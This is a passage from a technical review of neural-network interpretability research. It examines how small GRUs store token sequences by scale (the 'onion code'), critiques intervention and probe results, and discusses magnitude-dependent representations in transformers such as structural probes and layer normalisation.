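Written numbers work similarly. In 0.1233, the same symbol 3 counts for 0.003 in the third decimal place and 0.0003 in the fourth. Together the two 3s contribute 0.0033, just as the two c's contribute 0.224. Each place in the toy model is worth 0.4 times the one before, so the model's base is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

A base of 2.5 would be far too small for 30 symbols on a single line, because ordinary place value needs a base at least as large as the number of symbols. In base 30, the ninth place is worth about 1.5 trillionths of the first. The onion code uses direction to tell the symbols apart, so the scale only has to keep the positions in order, and any base above 2 is enough whether there are 30 symbols or 3,000. This is also the main reason to expect a small network to use the onion code. The onion code needs only one direction per symbol, while a network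 that stores positions linearly needs a separate direction for each pair of symbol and position.

Siegelmann and Sontag's base-4 stack stores a sequence purely by place value. Each push shrinks the items already stored, so the last item in is the first out. The onion code instead leaves the stored tokens unchanged and writes each new one at a smaller scale, so tokens come out in the order they went in.

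A GRU could do either. With its gate fixed at 0.6, it multiplies the old state by 0.4 and adds 0.6 times the new token, which is a stack push in base 2.5. Recall from that state would run from the newest token to the oldest. The repeat task requires the oldest token first, so the gates have to close.

### Order of access and numerical precision

A network that needs the fifth token from an onion code has to output or compute the first four. This is enough for the repeat task, which asks for all the tokens from the beginning. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the code suits recall in order or in reverse order but cannot serve as general storage, and that it may not be useful for more complex, realistic tasks. A language model often has to retrieve one particular item from its context, such as the capital of a country mentioned several sentences earlier, and an onion code would be poorly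 suited to this. Csordás and colleagues suspect that other gated recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, would also learn the code, but they tested only GRUs.

The other limit is numerical precision. Each token is smaller than the one before it, so rounding errors eventually become larger than the last tokens. Csordás and colleagues report that their networks learned the code without trouble even in the 16-bit bf16 format. *Leveraging the bfloat16 Artificial Intelligence Datatype For Higher-Precision Computations* (2019) explains that bf16 keeps the 8 exponent bits of an ordinary 32-bit number, and so its range, but cuts the 24 bits of precision to 8. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.004 apart, and rounding can erase any addition smaller than half of that. In the toy model the eighth token has a scale of 0.0016 and the ninth 0.00066, so an entry that already holds a value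 in this range would lose both.

It is therefore surprising that nine tokens fit. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many entries of the state carry redundant copies, which the network can combine as an ensemble. The floating-point format may also help, because its values are much more finely spaced close to zero (near 0.001, bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart). If the early tokens contribute almost nothing to an entry, the contributions of the late tokens are the largest there and survive rounding.

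The length of the sequence is limited by how well the output layer can pick out the last token, not by the total amount of information. Nine tokens from 30 symbols take about 44 bits, which is too much for one 16-bit number but very little for 64 of them. In the toy model, the ninth token's score is only 0.00066 higher than any other symbol's, so unless the output weights are very large, the softmax gives it barely more than the one-in-thirty probability it would get from a blank state. Taking the highest score still gives the right answer if nothing else has disturbed the state by that much. Csordás and colleagues tested sequences of up to nine tokens and say the capacity of the code remains unclear.

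## How the scale code was detected and which networks used it

Csordás and colleagues expected their networks to store tokens linearly, and tested two linear accounts before considering the onion code, which is based on scale. In each test, they edited the hidden state at the end of the input and then let the network recall from the edited state with its weights unchanged. If the account is right, the network should output the intended sequence. The scores below are averages over five trained networks of each size.

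### One subspace per token

The simplest hypothesis is that each position has its own subspace of the hidden state. To test it, Csordás and colleagues drew a random target sequence, such as (b, d, a, c), and picked each position with probability one half. Suppose they picked positions 1 and 3. The base input has random tokens at the picked positions and the target's tokens elsewhere, as in (x, d, y, c). The source input has the target's tokens at the picked positions and random tokens elsewhere, as in (b, q, a, m). If the hypothesis holds, copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source state into the base state should make the network output (b, d, a, c). The test is strict because any trace of the source's random tokens in the copied subspaces can spoil the output.

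The search for the subspaces used DAS, which normally requires the researcher to choose how many rotated coordinates to assign to the variable. The right number is hard to guess for nine positions, which may not all need the same number. Every sequence has a first token but only one in nine has a ninth, so a network might give the early positions more coordinates.

Csordás and colleagues therefore also learned which coordinates belong to which position. They represented this assignment as a table A with one row for each rotated coordinate and ten columns, one for each position and one for coordinates that belong to no position, such as any that might store the sequence length. Each row contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. To replace the token at position k, they applied DAS as usual, copying from the source the coordinates marked 1 in column k.

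Gradient descent can't adjust zeros and ones in small steps, so each cell had a trainable real-valued score. Random noise was added to the scores, and the highest-scoring cell in each row got the 1. Gradients were calculated as if this hard choice were a softmax over the row, a method called the Gumbel-softmax with a straight-through estimator. The GRU stayed frozen while training adjusted the rotation and the scores to make the GRU's output match the target.

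The search worked on large networks, scoring 1.00 at 1,024 entries and 0.91 at 512. It scored only 0.18 at 256 entries and 0.01 or less at 128 and below, although all of these networks repeat their inputs almost perfectly.

### One subspace per pair of neighbours

Because the GRU receives its own previous output during recall, it could instead store order as pairs, holding (a, b, c, d) as ab, bc and cd. After it outputs b, it would receive b as input, find the pair bc and output c. This fails when symbols repeat. In (a, b, a, c), for example, the token after a could be b or c. With 30 symbols, about 41% of random six-token sequences contain a repeat, so pairs can't be the whole mechanism, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge.

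Each token now belongs to two pairs, so replacing it means replacing two subspaces. The source also has to match the target at the neighbouring positions. To write c into the third place of (a, b, x, d), one could copy the subspaces for bc and cd from the source (q, b, c, d). Csordás and colleagues changed one token at a time. With several changes, most of the state would have come from the source, making the test too easy.

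The pair test did better on medium-sized networks, scoring 0.97 at 256 entries and 0.54 at 128. At 64 and 48 it scored 0.01. Any network that passes the single-token test should also pass the pair test, because the pair test copies everything the single-token test copies, plus the neighbouring tokens.

### The onion intervention

The gradually closing gates of the smallest networks suggested the third account, in which each position has a scale instead of a subspace. To change the token at position j, the onion intervention removes the old token and adds the new one, both at the scale for that position:

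- h_new = h + s ⊙ (E(new) − E(old))
- s = gγ^j + βj + b

E is a table with one vector for each of the 30 symbols, learned from scratch and separately from the GRU's own input vectors. The scale s is also a vector, because each entry of the hidden state has its own g, γ, β and b. The main term is gγ^j, where g sets the overall size and γ is the factor by which the scale shrinks from one position to the next. The term βj adds a linear change with position, and b is a constant offset.

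In the toy model of the last section, every entry has g = 2.5, γ = 0.4 and β = b = 0, which gives the scales 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. The state for (a, b, c, c) is E(a) + 0.4E(b) + 0.224E(c). To change the second token to c, the intervention adds 0.4(E(c) − E(b)), which leaves E(a) + 0.624E(c). Recall then outputs the intended sequence (a, c, c, c), with the coefficient of E(c) falling from 0.624 to 0.224 to 0.064 over the last three tokens.

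This table gives the accuracy of all three interventions:

| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion intervention | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At size 64, the onion intervention scores 0.87 and the pair test scores 0.01. The network itself repeats only 97% of sequences correctly, so the ceiling is about 0.97. The onion intervention has fewer fitted parameters than the DAS search, so parameter count doesn't explain its higher score. It has 2,176 parameters (34 vectors of 64 entries), while the DAS search has 2,016 in the rotation and 640 in the assignment table.

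When Csordás and colleagues fixed both γ and β at 1 as a control, accuracy fell to 0.21. They seem to have intended this control to remove position-dependent scales, but the printed formula becomes s = g + b + j, which still changes by 1 at each position. If g + b is −10 in some entry, the nine scales run from −9 to −1, and the learned token vectors can compensate for the minus sign. The control therefore allows scales that shrink in equal steps but not scales that shrink by a constant factor. If the intended value was β = 0, the scale would be the same everywhere and the intervention could not target a particular position. With either value of β, the scales need the exponential term to work well.

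The onion intervention differs from an ordinary interchange intervention because the new token comes from a learned table, not from the network's state on another input. Csordás and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent if the state is described in terms of its layers. A probe decodes the sequence, and the state becomes a list of the corresponding token vectors plus the remainder after subtracting them at their scales. Swapping one item in this list and adding everything up again gives the same result as the formula above. The equivalence is approximate because it depends on the probe decoding correctly. It also relies on a nonlinear map from the state to the variables, which causes problems when researchers don't restrict the form of the map.

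They also point out that the learned table gives tokens a meaning "external to the underlying model". The network's response shows that it treats the new vector as the new token, but does not directly show that it would have written that vector itself. However, the intervention also has to remove the old token, which would usually fail if the network had stored that token in a very different form.

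### Whole sequences and single positions

The scores appear to count whole sequences, so one wrong token makes the output a failure. Csordás and colleagues report "exact-match accuracy" for the repeat task and require the output after an intervention to match the target exactly. Their numbers also fit this reading. Even an edit with no effect would leave the base sequence, which matches the target at about half of the positions, so a token-by-token score of 0.00 would be very hard to get.

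The single-token test can score low even when many individual replacements work, because it replaces about half the tokens of a sequence at once and counts a success only if all the replacements work. If each replacement worked half the time, independently of the others, the score would be close to the 0.18 measured at size 256. The other two tests change one token per trial, so the first row of the table is not directly comparable with the other two. The pair test is the fairer comparison for the onion intervention.

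The late positions have the opposite problem. Csordás and colleagues made sure that no test sequence occurred in the training set. A million training sequences almost certainly include all 30 one-token and all 900 two-token sequences, so nearly all test sequences must have four to nine tokens. If an experimenter picks the position to change with equal probability within each of these sequences, positions seven, eight and nine make up about 12% of the trials. An onion intervention that always worked on the first six positions and never on the last three would then score 0.88, about the same as the measured 0.87.

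Csordás and colleagues describe the intervention as working with about 90% accuracy "across positions", but the published scores are averages over positions. They could hide failures at the end of the sequence, where an onion code is most fragile because the tokens are stored at tiny magnitudes. The trained networks do recall long sequences, so they must store the last tokens somehow, but it is less certain than the average suggests that they store them at the scales the fitted formula predicts.

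### Probes that failed and probes that worked

Csordás and colleagues also trained five probes on the frozen hidden states. The linear and MLP probes predicted the whole sequence in one pass, scoring each of the 30 symbols at each of the nine positions. Two others were new GRU decoders that started from the frozen state and produced one token per step. Only one of them received its own previous output as input, as the original network did.

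The fifth was an onion probe, which peels the state in the same way as the toy model, using scales that follow the same formula as in the intervention. At each step, a small MLP picks the token to subtract. The MLP first applies layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales its input to a standard size. Csordás and colleagues found that this greatly speeds up training but isn't strictly necessary. It probably helps because the remainder shrinks with each token removed, and normalisation rescales it before classification.

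| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| MLP probe | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRU decoder without feedback | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRU decoder with feedback | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

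Using a more flexible probe is not a reliable way to look for nonlinear codes. At size 64, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and an MLP probe 4%, from networks that recall 97% of them. A researcher who compared these two probes could easily conclude that the state doesn't contain the sequence. The successful probes all had feedback from their own previous output.

In the toy code, the MLP probe would have to distinguish up to 512 position combinations per symbol in a single pass, while the onion probe only ever has to find the largest token.

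These scores also seem to count only fully correct sequences, which makes the failures look more complete than they are. If errors were independent, a probe that named 43% of tokens correctly would get about 1% of the test sequences entirely right, and the MLP probe's 4% would correspond to about 57% of tokens. Guessing would get one token in 30 right. A linear probe can always read the first token in an ideal onion code, so a good deal of information about the early positions could be linearly readable despite the low scores.

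Csordás and colleagues go too far in concluding that a decoder without feedback cannot decode an onion code. Theirs recovered a quarter of the sequences from networks of size 64 and 86% from networks of size 128, though the larger networks may not use a pure onion code. The last section also gave a reason to expect that a sufficiently precise nonlinear function could decode an onion code. The paper's result is better evidence that decoders without feedback are hard to train.

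### The networks without feedback

Another possible explanation for the failure of DAS on small networks is that nine separate subspaces are difficult to find in a state of 64 entries, even when they exist. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained a second set of GRUs on the same task but fed them a blank token at every recall step instead of their previous output. Without this feedback, a network has no signal for which layer to remove next, so the onion code loses its advantage.

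A recurrent network can still do the task linearly. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) derives one way to do this in theory. Each stored item has its own subspace, and at every step the recurrent weights move each item to the next subspace. The next item therefore arrives in the subspace that the output layer reads from, and the network doesn't need its previous output fed back as input.

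The GRUs without feedback repeated essentially every test sequence when their hidden states had 64 or more entries. With 48 entries they repeated only 88%, and results varied widely between runs. Csordás and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the number of directions the network must keep separate in 48 dimensions. They put this number at 300, although 30 symbols times nine positions gives 270. The networks with feedback reached 95% with 48 entries.

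| Hidden size, no feedback | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per token | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion intervention | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Linear probe | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MLP probe | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
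| GRU decoder without feedback | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRU decoder with feedback | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 128 entries, the single-token search scored 1.00 on the networks without feedback and 0.01 on those with it. At 64, the pair search scored 0.95 without feedback and 0.01 with it, and the linear probe scored 0.89 and 0.01. DAS can therefore find linear codes in networks this small, and its failure on the networks with feedback reflects how those networks store tokens. The control doesn't extend to 48 entries, where the pair search scored only 0.18 on the networks without feedback, so its failure on those with feedback could be a limit of the method. An appendix to the paper nevertheless describes the pair search as successful at every size.

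The control also casts some doubt on the idea that networks store pairs. Pairs were expected because a network could look up the token it had just received, but a network without feedback receives nothing to look up. Yet at 64 entries the pair search scored 0.95 on these networks, while the single-token search scored 0.37. Another explanation is that the codes for neighbouring tokens overlap. If traces of the third token spill into the subspace for the second, copying only that subspace brings in part of the wrong token. The pair test avoids this because it copies both subspaces from a source whose neighbouring tokens already match. A linear probe can read overlapping codes, which would explain its score of 0.89. The pair test cannot distinguish stored pairs from overlapping codes, though Csordás and colleagues take its score as a sign that these networks store pairs.

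Feedback makes a difference at 256 entries, where the single-token search scored 0.18 with it and 1.00 without it. This fits the lookup idea. Medium-sized networks with feedback may store pairs, and the small ones without it may only have overlapping positions.

### Why the onion intervention also works on linear codes

The onion intervention scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on networks with feedback and at least 256 entries, where DAS had already found linear subspaces. It reached 0.98 at size 1,024 on the networks without feedback, where there is no reason to expect an onion code. A high score on a large network is therefore not evidence that the network uses an onion code.

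The intervention is this flexible because its scales can differ from entry to entry. In the simplified large network of the last section, one group of entries holds the first token, another the second, and so on. To change the first token, the intervention needs a scale of 1 in the first group and 0 everywhere else. With g = 10 and γ = 0.1, the scales in the first group are 1 for the first token, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third, so edits to later tokens barely change that group.

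The middle groups are harder to fit. The scale is zero only where an exponential curve crosses a straight line, which happens at most twice when γ is positive. The scale for the fifth group therefore can't be zero at all eight other positions, so changing another token will disturb the fifth one a little. The network still gives the right output if the disturbance is too small to change which symbol has the highest score.

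Csordás and colleagues offer a similar explanation. In all their networks, the gates start open and close as the sequence goes on. The intervention can't reproduce a sharp closing, but they suggest that many entries with different decay rates can together approximate one. Smaller networks have fewer entries to combine, which fits the drop in scores for networks without feedback, from 0.98 at 1,024 entries to 0.76 at 128 and 0.41 at 64.

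This makes size 64 the best place to compare the two codes. The onion intervention scored 0.87 on the networks with feedback and 0.41 on those without, so it separates them, though not cleanly. The onion probe scored 0.97 and 0.96, so it doesn't separate them. The evidence for an onion code at this size is that both linear searches and the linear probe failed but did much better on the control networks, and that the gates close gradually. The evidence at size 48 is a little weaker because the DAS control failed there, although the onion intervention still scored 0.83 with feedback and 0.24 without.

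The networks with 128 entries and feedback are hard to classify. Csordás and colleagues list this size in their introduction among those with a linear subspace for each position, but the single-token search scored 0.01. The pair search worked about half the time, and the linear probe recovered 31% of sequences. The onion intervention scored 0.89, compared with 0.76 on linear networks of the same size, but this gap is too small to settle the classification. These networks may store some positions linearly and others by scale. Scores for each position would help test this.

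### Other recurrent networks and transformers

No one seems to have repeated the experiment on another architecture. In their survey, Lee and colleagues list the GRU as the only case of an onion code.

The closest follow-up is *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026). Zhang and McCoy trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens drawn from 20 symbols. Every network had 256 entries in its hidden state and reached perfect accuracy. They then approximated the hidden states with a formula that has a learned vector for each symbol and each position. For each token, the formula multiplies every entry of the symbol's vector by every entry of the position's vector. It then adds up the results for the six tokens and applies a linear map. The rebuilt states explained about 94% of the variance of the real ones. When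 the network's own decoder received a rebuilt state in place of the real one, it gave the correct output 99.97% of the time.

Zhang and McCoy take this as strong evidence that the states have the structure of the formula, but an onion code has that structure too. If the position vectors all point the same way and have lengths 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on, the formula reduces to a sum of token vectors at shrinking scales. Zhang and McCoy's method of reading out a token requires linearly independent position vectors, which these are not, but a good reconstruction doesn't require them. In their test of analogies, the state for (2, 1, 7), minus the state for (3, 1, 0), plus the state for (3, 5, 0), should be close to the state for (2, 5, 7). This picked the right sequence 99.2% of the time. An ideal onion code would also pass, because each token adds its own term to the sum.

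Linear probes were nearly perfect at every position of the plain recurrent networks but did worse at some positions of the GRUs and LSTMs. Partial storage by scale or overlap between positions could cause this. The networks had little need to save space, since six positions and 20 symbols make only 120 combinations, fewer than the 256 entries available. An LSTM with 64 entries or fewer, trained on the longer repeat task, would better test whether the onion code extends beyond GRUs.

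Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly to learn about state-space models, a newer family of networks that also carry a state from step to step. They think onion codes could appear in these models and in transformers, but they tested neither. The closest transformer example is the small attention-only transformer in *Order by Scale*.

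## Neurons and directions whose meaning depends on activation strength

The onion code uses scale to record a token's place in a sequence. Scale could also distinguish concepts, so that a weak activation along a direction stands for one concept and a strong activation for another. Several studies of transformers report something like this, though most of their results have other explanations.

### A band on a line, and two shells

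Suppose the projection of an activation vector onto some direction is 0 when neither of two concepts is present, 1 for concept A and 2 for concept B. A threshold at 1.5 detects B. No threshold detects A, because A lies between the other two cases, and the best threshold classifies two of the three cases correctly. A logistic probe for A, trained on equal numbers of each case, ends up with a weight of zero because the average projection is 1 both for A and for the other two cases together. It therefore outputs a probability of one third for every input.

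Detecting A means checking whether the projection x lies in a band, such as 0.5 to 1.5. Two ReLU neurons can do this using the XOR formula from the first section, with x in place of h₁ + h₂.

The failure also depends on what the probe is trained to distinguish. A probe that chooses among "nothing", A and B can give them the scores 0, x − 0.5 and 2x − 2. "Nothing" then scores highest when x is below 0.5, A when x is between 0.5 and 1.5, and B when x is above 1.5. Each score is a weighted sum, so a linear readout with a softmax does identify A. But the researcher needs to know that B exists and have labels for it. Someone who names the direction from its strongest examples will see only B.

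Extra labels don't help in the next example. Activation vectors for concept A now lie at distance 1 from the origin and those for concept B at distance 2, both in random directions. Both concepts have a mean of zero, so a logistic probe again learns zero weights and performs at chance. The best threshold on a projection does a little better because B's vectors extend farther along any line. It is right 67% of the time in two dimensions and about 58% of the time in a space with many dimensions. The squared norm is always 1 for A and 4 for B, so a threshold at 2.5 separates them perfectly. Since the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries, a linear probe trained on the squared entries would succeed.

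### Activation ranges in language models

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked for bands in language models, using "neuron" to mean a single entry of a hidden state. Their models included BERT and GPT-2, both fine-tuned to classify text, and Llama 3.2 3B, prompted with a few examples. The texts had labels such as news topic (the AG News dataset), emotion, or one of 14 encyclopedia categories (DBpedia).

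One study ranked the neurons for each concept by average absolute activation and kept the top 30%. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the top neurons for one class of film review were also top neurons for the opposite class. Some of this overlap comes from the ranking itself, because a neuron with large activations on every input ranks high for every concept, whether or not it distinguishes between them.

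For a given neuron, the activations for each concept formed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and the curves for different concepts often had different centres. The abstract describes their overlap as minimal, but figures in the appendix vary widely. This table gives the share of comparisons between concepts in which the overlap was small or large:

| Model | Dataset | Overlap under 25% | Overlap over 75% |
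|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBpedia | 86% | 4% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56% | 12% |
| BERT | AG News | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-2 | DBpedia | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | AG News | 23% | 24% |
| Llama | DBpedia | 27% | 24% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4% | 42% |
| Llama | AG News | 18% | 28% |

Fine-tuning on a classification task rewards a model for separating exactly these classes. Llama had no such training, and its concepts overlapped the most.

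Haider and colleagues then gave each concept a range on each neuron, running from 2.5 standard deviations below the concept's mean to 2.5 above it. If the curve is normal, this covers about 99% of the concept's activations. To erase a concept, they set each selected neuron to zero whenever its value fell inside the concept's range, and left it alone otherwise. For comparison, they set the same neurons to zero on every input. They did this near the end of the network, to half of the neurons in BERT and GPT-2 and 30% of those in Llama. The table gives the resulting fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on the target concept and on the other concepts:

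| Model and dataset | Target, whole neuron | Target, range only | Others, whole neuron | Others, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Intervening only on the activation range erased the target concept about as well as intervening on whole neurons and did less harm to the other concepts, although the harm to Llama was still severe. Llama's perplexity (lower is better) rose from 7.0 to about 8 with the range and to about 12 or 13 with whole neurons. BERT's accuracy on the other concepts fell little under either method.

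A fixed range of this width spares other concepts only if the concepts' average activations are far apart. If two concepts' activation curves have the same width, the range for one covers 93% of the other's activations when their centres are one standard deviation apart, 69% at two and 31% at three. The experiment is good evidence that a neuron's value carries some information about the concept, because otherwise the range would have spared nothing. But the same benefit would appear whenever concepts have different averages on a neuron, whatever the reason, so it doesn't show that later layers use one range to represent A and another to represent B.

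### Scaling a whole layer

Three years earlier, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) had changed activation strength directly, by multiplying all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by the same factor. This leaves the direction of the layer's activation vector unchanged, but it changed the features in later layers and the predicted class. For example, scaling up the activations from a picture of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah.

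A direction's meaning can depend on its activation strength because later neurons have offsets. Suppose a projection x feeds two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(3x − 4). They output (1, 0) at x = 1, (2, 2) at x = 2, and (3, 5) at x = 3. If the first output is the score for "cougar" and the second is the score for "cheetah", raising x from 1 to 3 changes the prediction from cougar to cheetah. Without the −4, the outputs would stay in the ratio 1 to 3 at every positive x. Scaling up a layer's activations would never change the prediction of a ReLU network with no offsets.

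Black and colleagues described this dependence on activation strength in terms of polytopes, which are regions of activation space where the same later ReLU neurons are switched on, so the rest of the network acts as one linear map plus an offset. They predicted that scaling an activation vector would change its direction's meaning where the vector crossed many polytope boundaries. The evidence only partly supported this. Boundaries were densest between the original activation and the origin, but the network's predicted class also changed often when they scaled the activation up, where boundaries were sparse.

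ReLU networks can therefore read a magnitude code. The experiment is weaker evidence that they do, because it pushes activations to sizes the network may never produce on its own. Black and colleagues accepted this point and wanted to use polytopes to identify the range within which a direction keeps its meaning. They also found directions in GPT-2 Small and InceptionV1 that seemed to keep a single meaning across many polytopes.

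### Three explanations of strength-dependent meaning

A neuron that activates at about 1 for concept A and about 2 for concept B could be part of a true magnitude code, in which the two strengths have unrelated meanings. It could also represent one concept at two intensities, such as "warm" and "hot". Or A and B could have different directions in the full activation space that happen to produce different values on this neuron.

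The last possibility is easy to miss when looking at one neuron at a time. Suppose the activation vector is (1, 2) for A, (2, −1) for B and (0, 0) for neither. The first neuron's activation is 0 for neither, 1 for A and 2 for B, as in the band example, but the band appears only when that neuron is considered alone. Because the vectors for A and B are at right angles, a linear probe on both neurons with weights (1, 2) outputs 5 for A and 0 for the other two cases.

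A magnitude code and a graded concept are harder to tell apart, because "warm" also lies in a band between "not warm" and "hot". Raising the activation and measuring the output can distinguish them, which makes Olah's scaling condition an experiment. If the direction represents temperature, words such as "heat" should become steadily more likely as the activation rises from 0 to 2. In a magnitude code, A's effects on the output should appear and then vanish as B's replace them.

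| Explanation | Linear probe on the whole vector | Raising the activation from A's level to B's |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude code | Cannot detect A on its own | A's effects give way to B's |
| One concept, two intensities | Predicts the intensity | The same effects grow stronger |
| Different directions | Detects A and B separately | Raising this neuron alone leaves A in place |

In the last case, raising the first neuron from 1 to 2 gives the vector (2, 2). The probe for A outputs 6, slightly more than before. A probe for B with weights (2, −1) outputs 2, compared with 5 for a real B.

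Haider and colleagues set activations to zero, which tests none of these predictions. Other evidence suggests that different concepts have different directions, at least in the fine-tuned models. GPT-2's linear output layer classified about 95% of news articles correctly, so the topics must be nearly linearly separable near the end of the network. The bell-shaped curves also fit this explanation. An entry of a hidden state is a sum of many small contributions, so it tends towards a normal distribution, and a concept with its own direction would shift the centre of that distribution.

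Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, give a related description of a neuron as a combination of categories from neurons in the previous layer. On this account, different mixtures can produce the same activation. For example, a neuron that adds half of one input to a quarter of another outputs 1 for both (2, 0) and (0, 4), so its activation alone does not show which category was present.

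Haider and colleagues offer some evidence for the other explanations. In Llama, neuron 1525 was mainly associated with science and technology. Articles near the centre of its activation range were about microchips, while those near the top also mentioned subscription plans and stock exchanges. They take such shifts as a sign that different concepts occupy different parts of a neuron's range. But the language model that judged these examples was given the class labels and each example's position in the range, so it was not blind to the hypothesis. A gradual shift from technology to the technology business also looks more like a graded mixture than a switch between unrelated meanings.

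They also tried steering, which adds a vector to the activations to push the model away from a concept. Steering barely affected one concept, which they took to mean that this concept has no clear direction. But they applied the vector at only one layer and one strength, so the failure could have other causes. Training a linear probe for that concept on the whole activation vector would test this more directly.

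### Syntactic depth as a squared length

The best evidence of a magnitude code in a pretrained language model concerns grammar. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "the dogs run", "run" is the root, "dogs" depends on "run", and "the" depends on "dogs", so their depths are 0, 1 and 2. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a network stores each word's depth as a squared length. Their depth probe learns a matrix B and predicts

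depth of word i ≈ ‖B·hᵢ‖²

where hᵢ is the word's activation vector. For each sentence, training minimises the average absolute difference between the two sides, as *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) sets out. A companion probe predicts the number of links between two words as ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

On BERT's large version, the depth probe identified the root of 90% of sentences, and its ranking of words by depth correlated with the true ranking at 0.89. ELMo, an older recurrent model, reached 87% and 0.87. Hewitt and Manning compared these scores with a baseline that passed ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, which reached 64% and 0.75. The random layer can also mix information from neighbouring words, so the gap is evidence that the models learned to represent syntax trees during training. In both trained models, the distance probe needed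 only 64 to 128 dimensions.

Squared length can represent a word's depth in a dependency tree. This works if the root is at the origin and each other word is one unit from the word it depends on, in a new direction at right angles to all the others. In "the dogs run", "run" is then at (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "the" at (1, 1), with squared lengths 0, 1 and 2. The squared distance from "the" to "run" is also 2, the number of links between them.

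The probe's success doesn't establish a magnitude code, because a weighted sum can also give the depth. In this example, the entries of the vectors add up to 0, 1 and 2, which are the depths. The same sum fails if another sentence uses the opposite directions, with "dogs" at (−1, 0) and "the" at (−1, −1), because the entries then add up to 0, −1 and −2 while the squared lengths stay the same. Whether depth in BERT is a true magnitude code depends on whether a linear probe that predicts depth directly does much worse than the squared length. Hewitt and Manning's main results compare different representations, not these two kinds of probe.

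White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix B but replaced the squared distance D between two words with 2 − 2·exp(−D/2σ²), which levels off for distant pairs. With the same number of parameters, this probe recovered more of the links between words from a multilingual BERT in all six languages they tried. The share recovered rose from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly.

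The formula doesn't support that conclusion. It always increases with D, so for any given B the two probes rank word pairs in the same order. The recovered tree depends only on that order, because it is the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The original probe would therefore recover exactly the same trees if it used the matrix that White and colleagues' probe learned. The gain must come from training, which concentrates on neighbouring words because the new formula stops penalising errors on distant pairs. White and colleagues note this focus and use it to explain why their probe did better at finding links than at ranking all the distances, where it had the best score in only two languages.

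Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce that work because they found its distance calculation unclear, so they designed their own version. Their gains in English were smaller, from 66.7% to 69.7% for the last layer of BERT and from 60.1% to 60.8% for BERT-large. Their printed formula reduces each word to a single number that depends only on ‖B·h‖, which would make it a pure magnitude readout. But single numbers can only arrange a sentence's words in a chain, which would make a score near 70% surprising, so their code may compute something else.

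### What layer normalisation does to a magnitude code

Nearly all large language models are transformers that apply layer normalisation to an activation vector before a layer reads it. The usual version computes

LN(h) = g ⊙ (h − m)/s + b

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of h, and g and b are learned. A simpler version, RMSNorm, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. It turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.85, 1.13). A layer that reads its input this way cannot give the two vectors different meanings.

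The shells of radius 1 and 2 merge in the same way, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, could separate them afterwards. But they stay separate if every vector also has an entry of fixed size. Suppose this entry is 1 and normalisation divides by the norm, which differs from RMSNorm only by a constant factor.

| | Inner shell | Outer shell |
|---|---|---|
| Norm before, with the extra entry | √(1 + 1) = 1.41 | √(4 + 1) = 2.24 |
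| Extra entry after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Length of the rest after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.89 |

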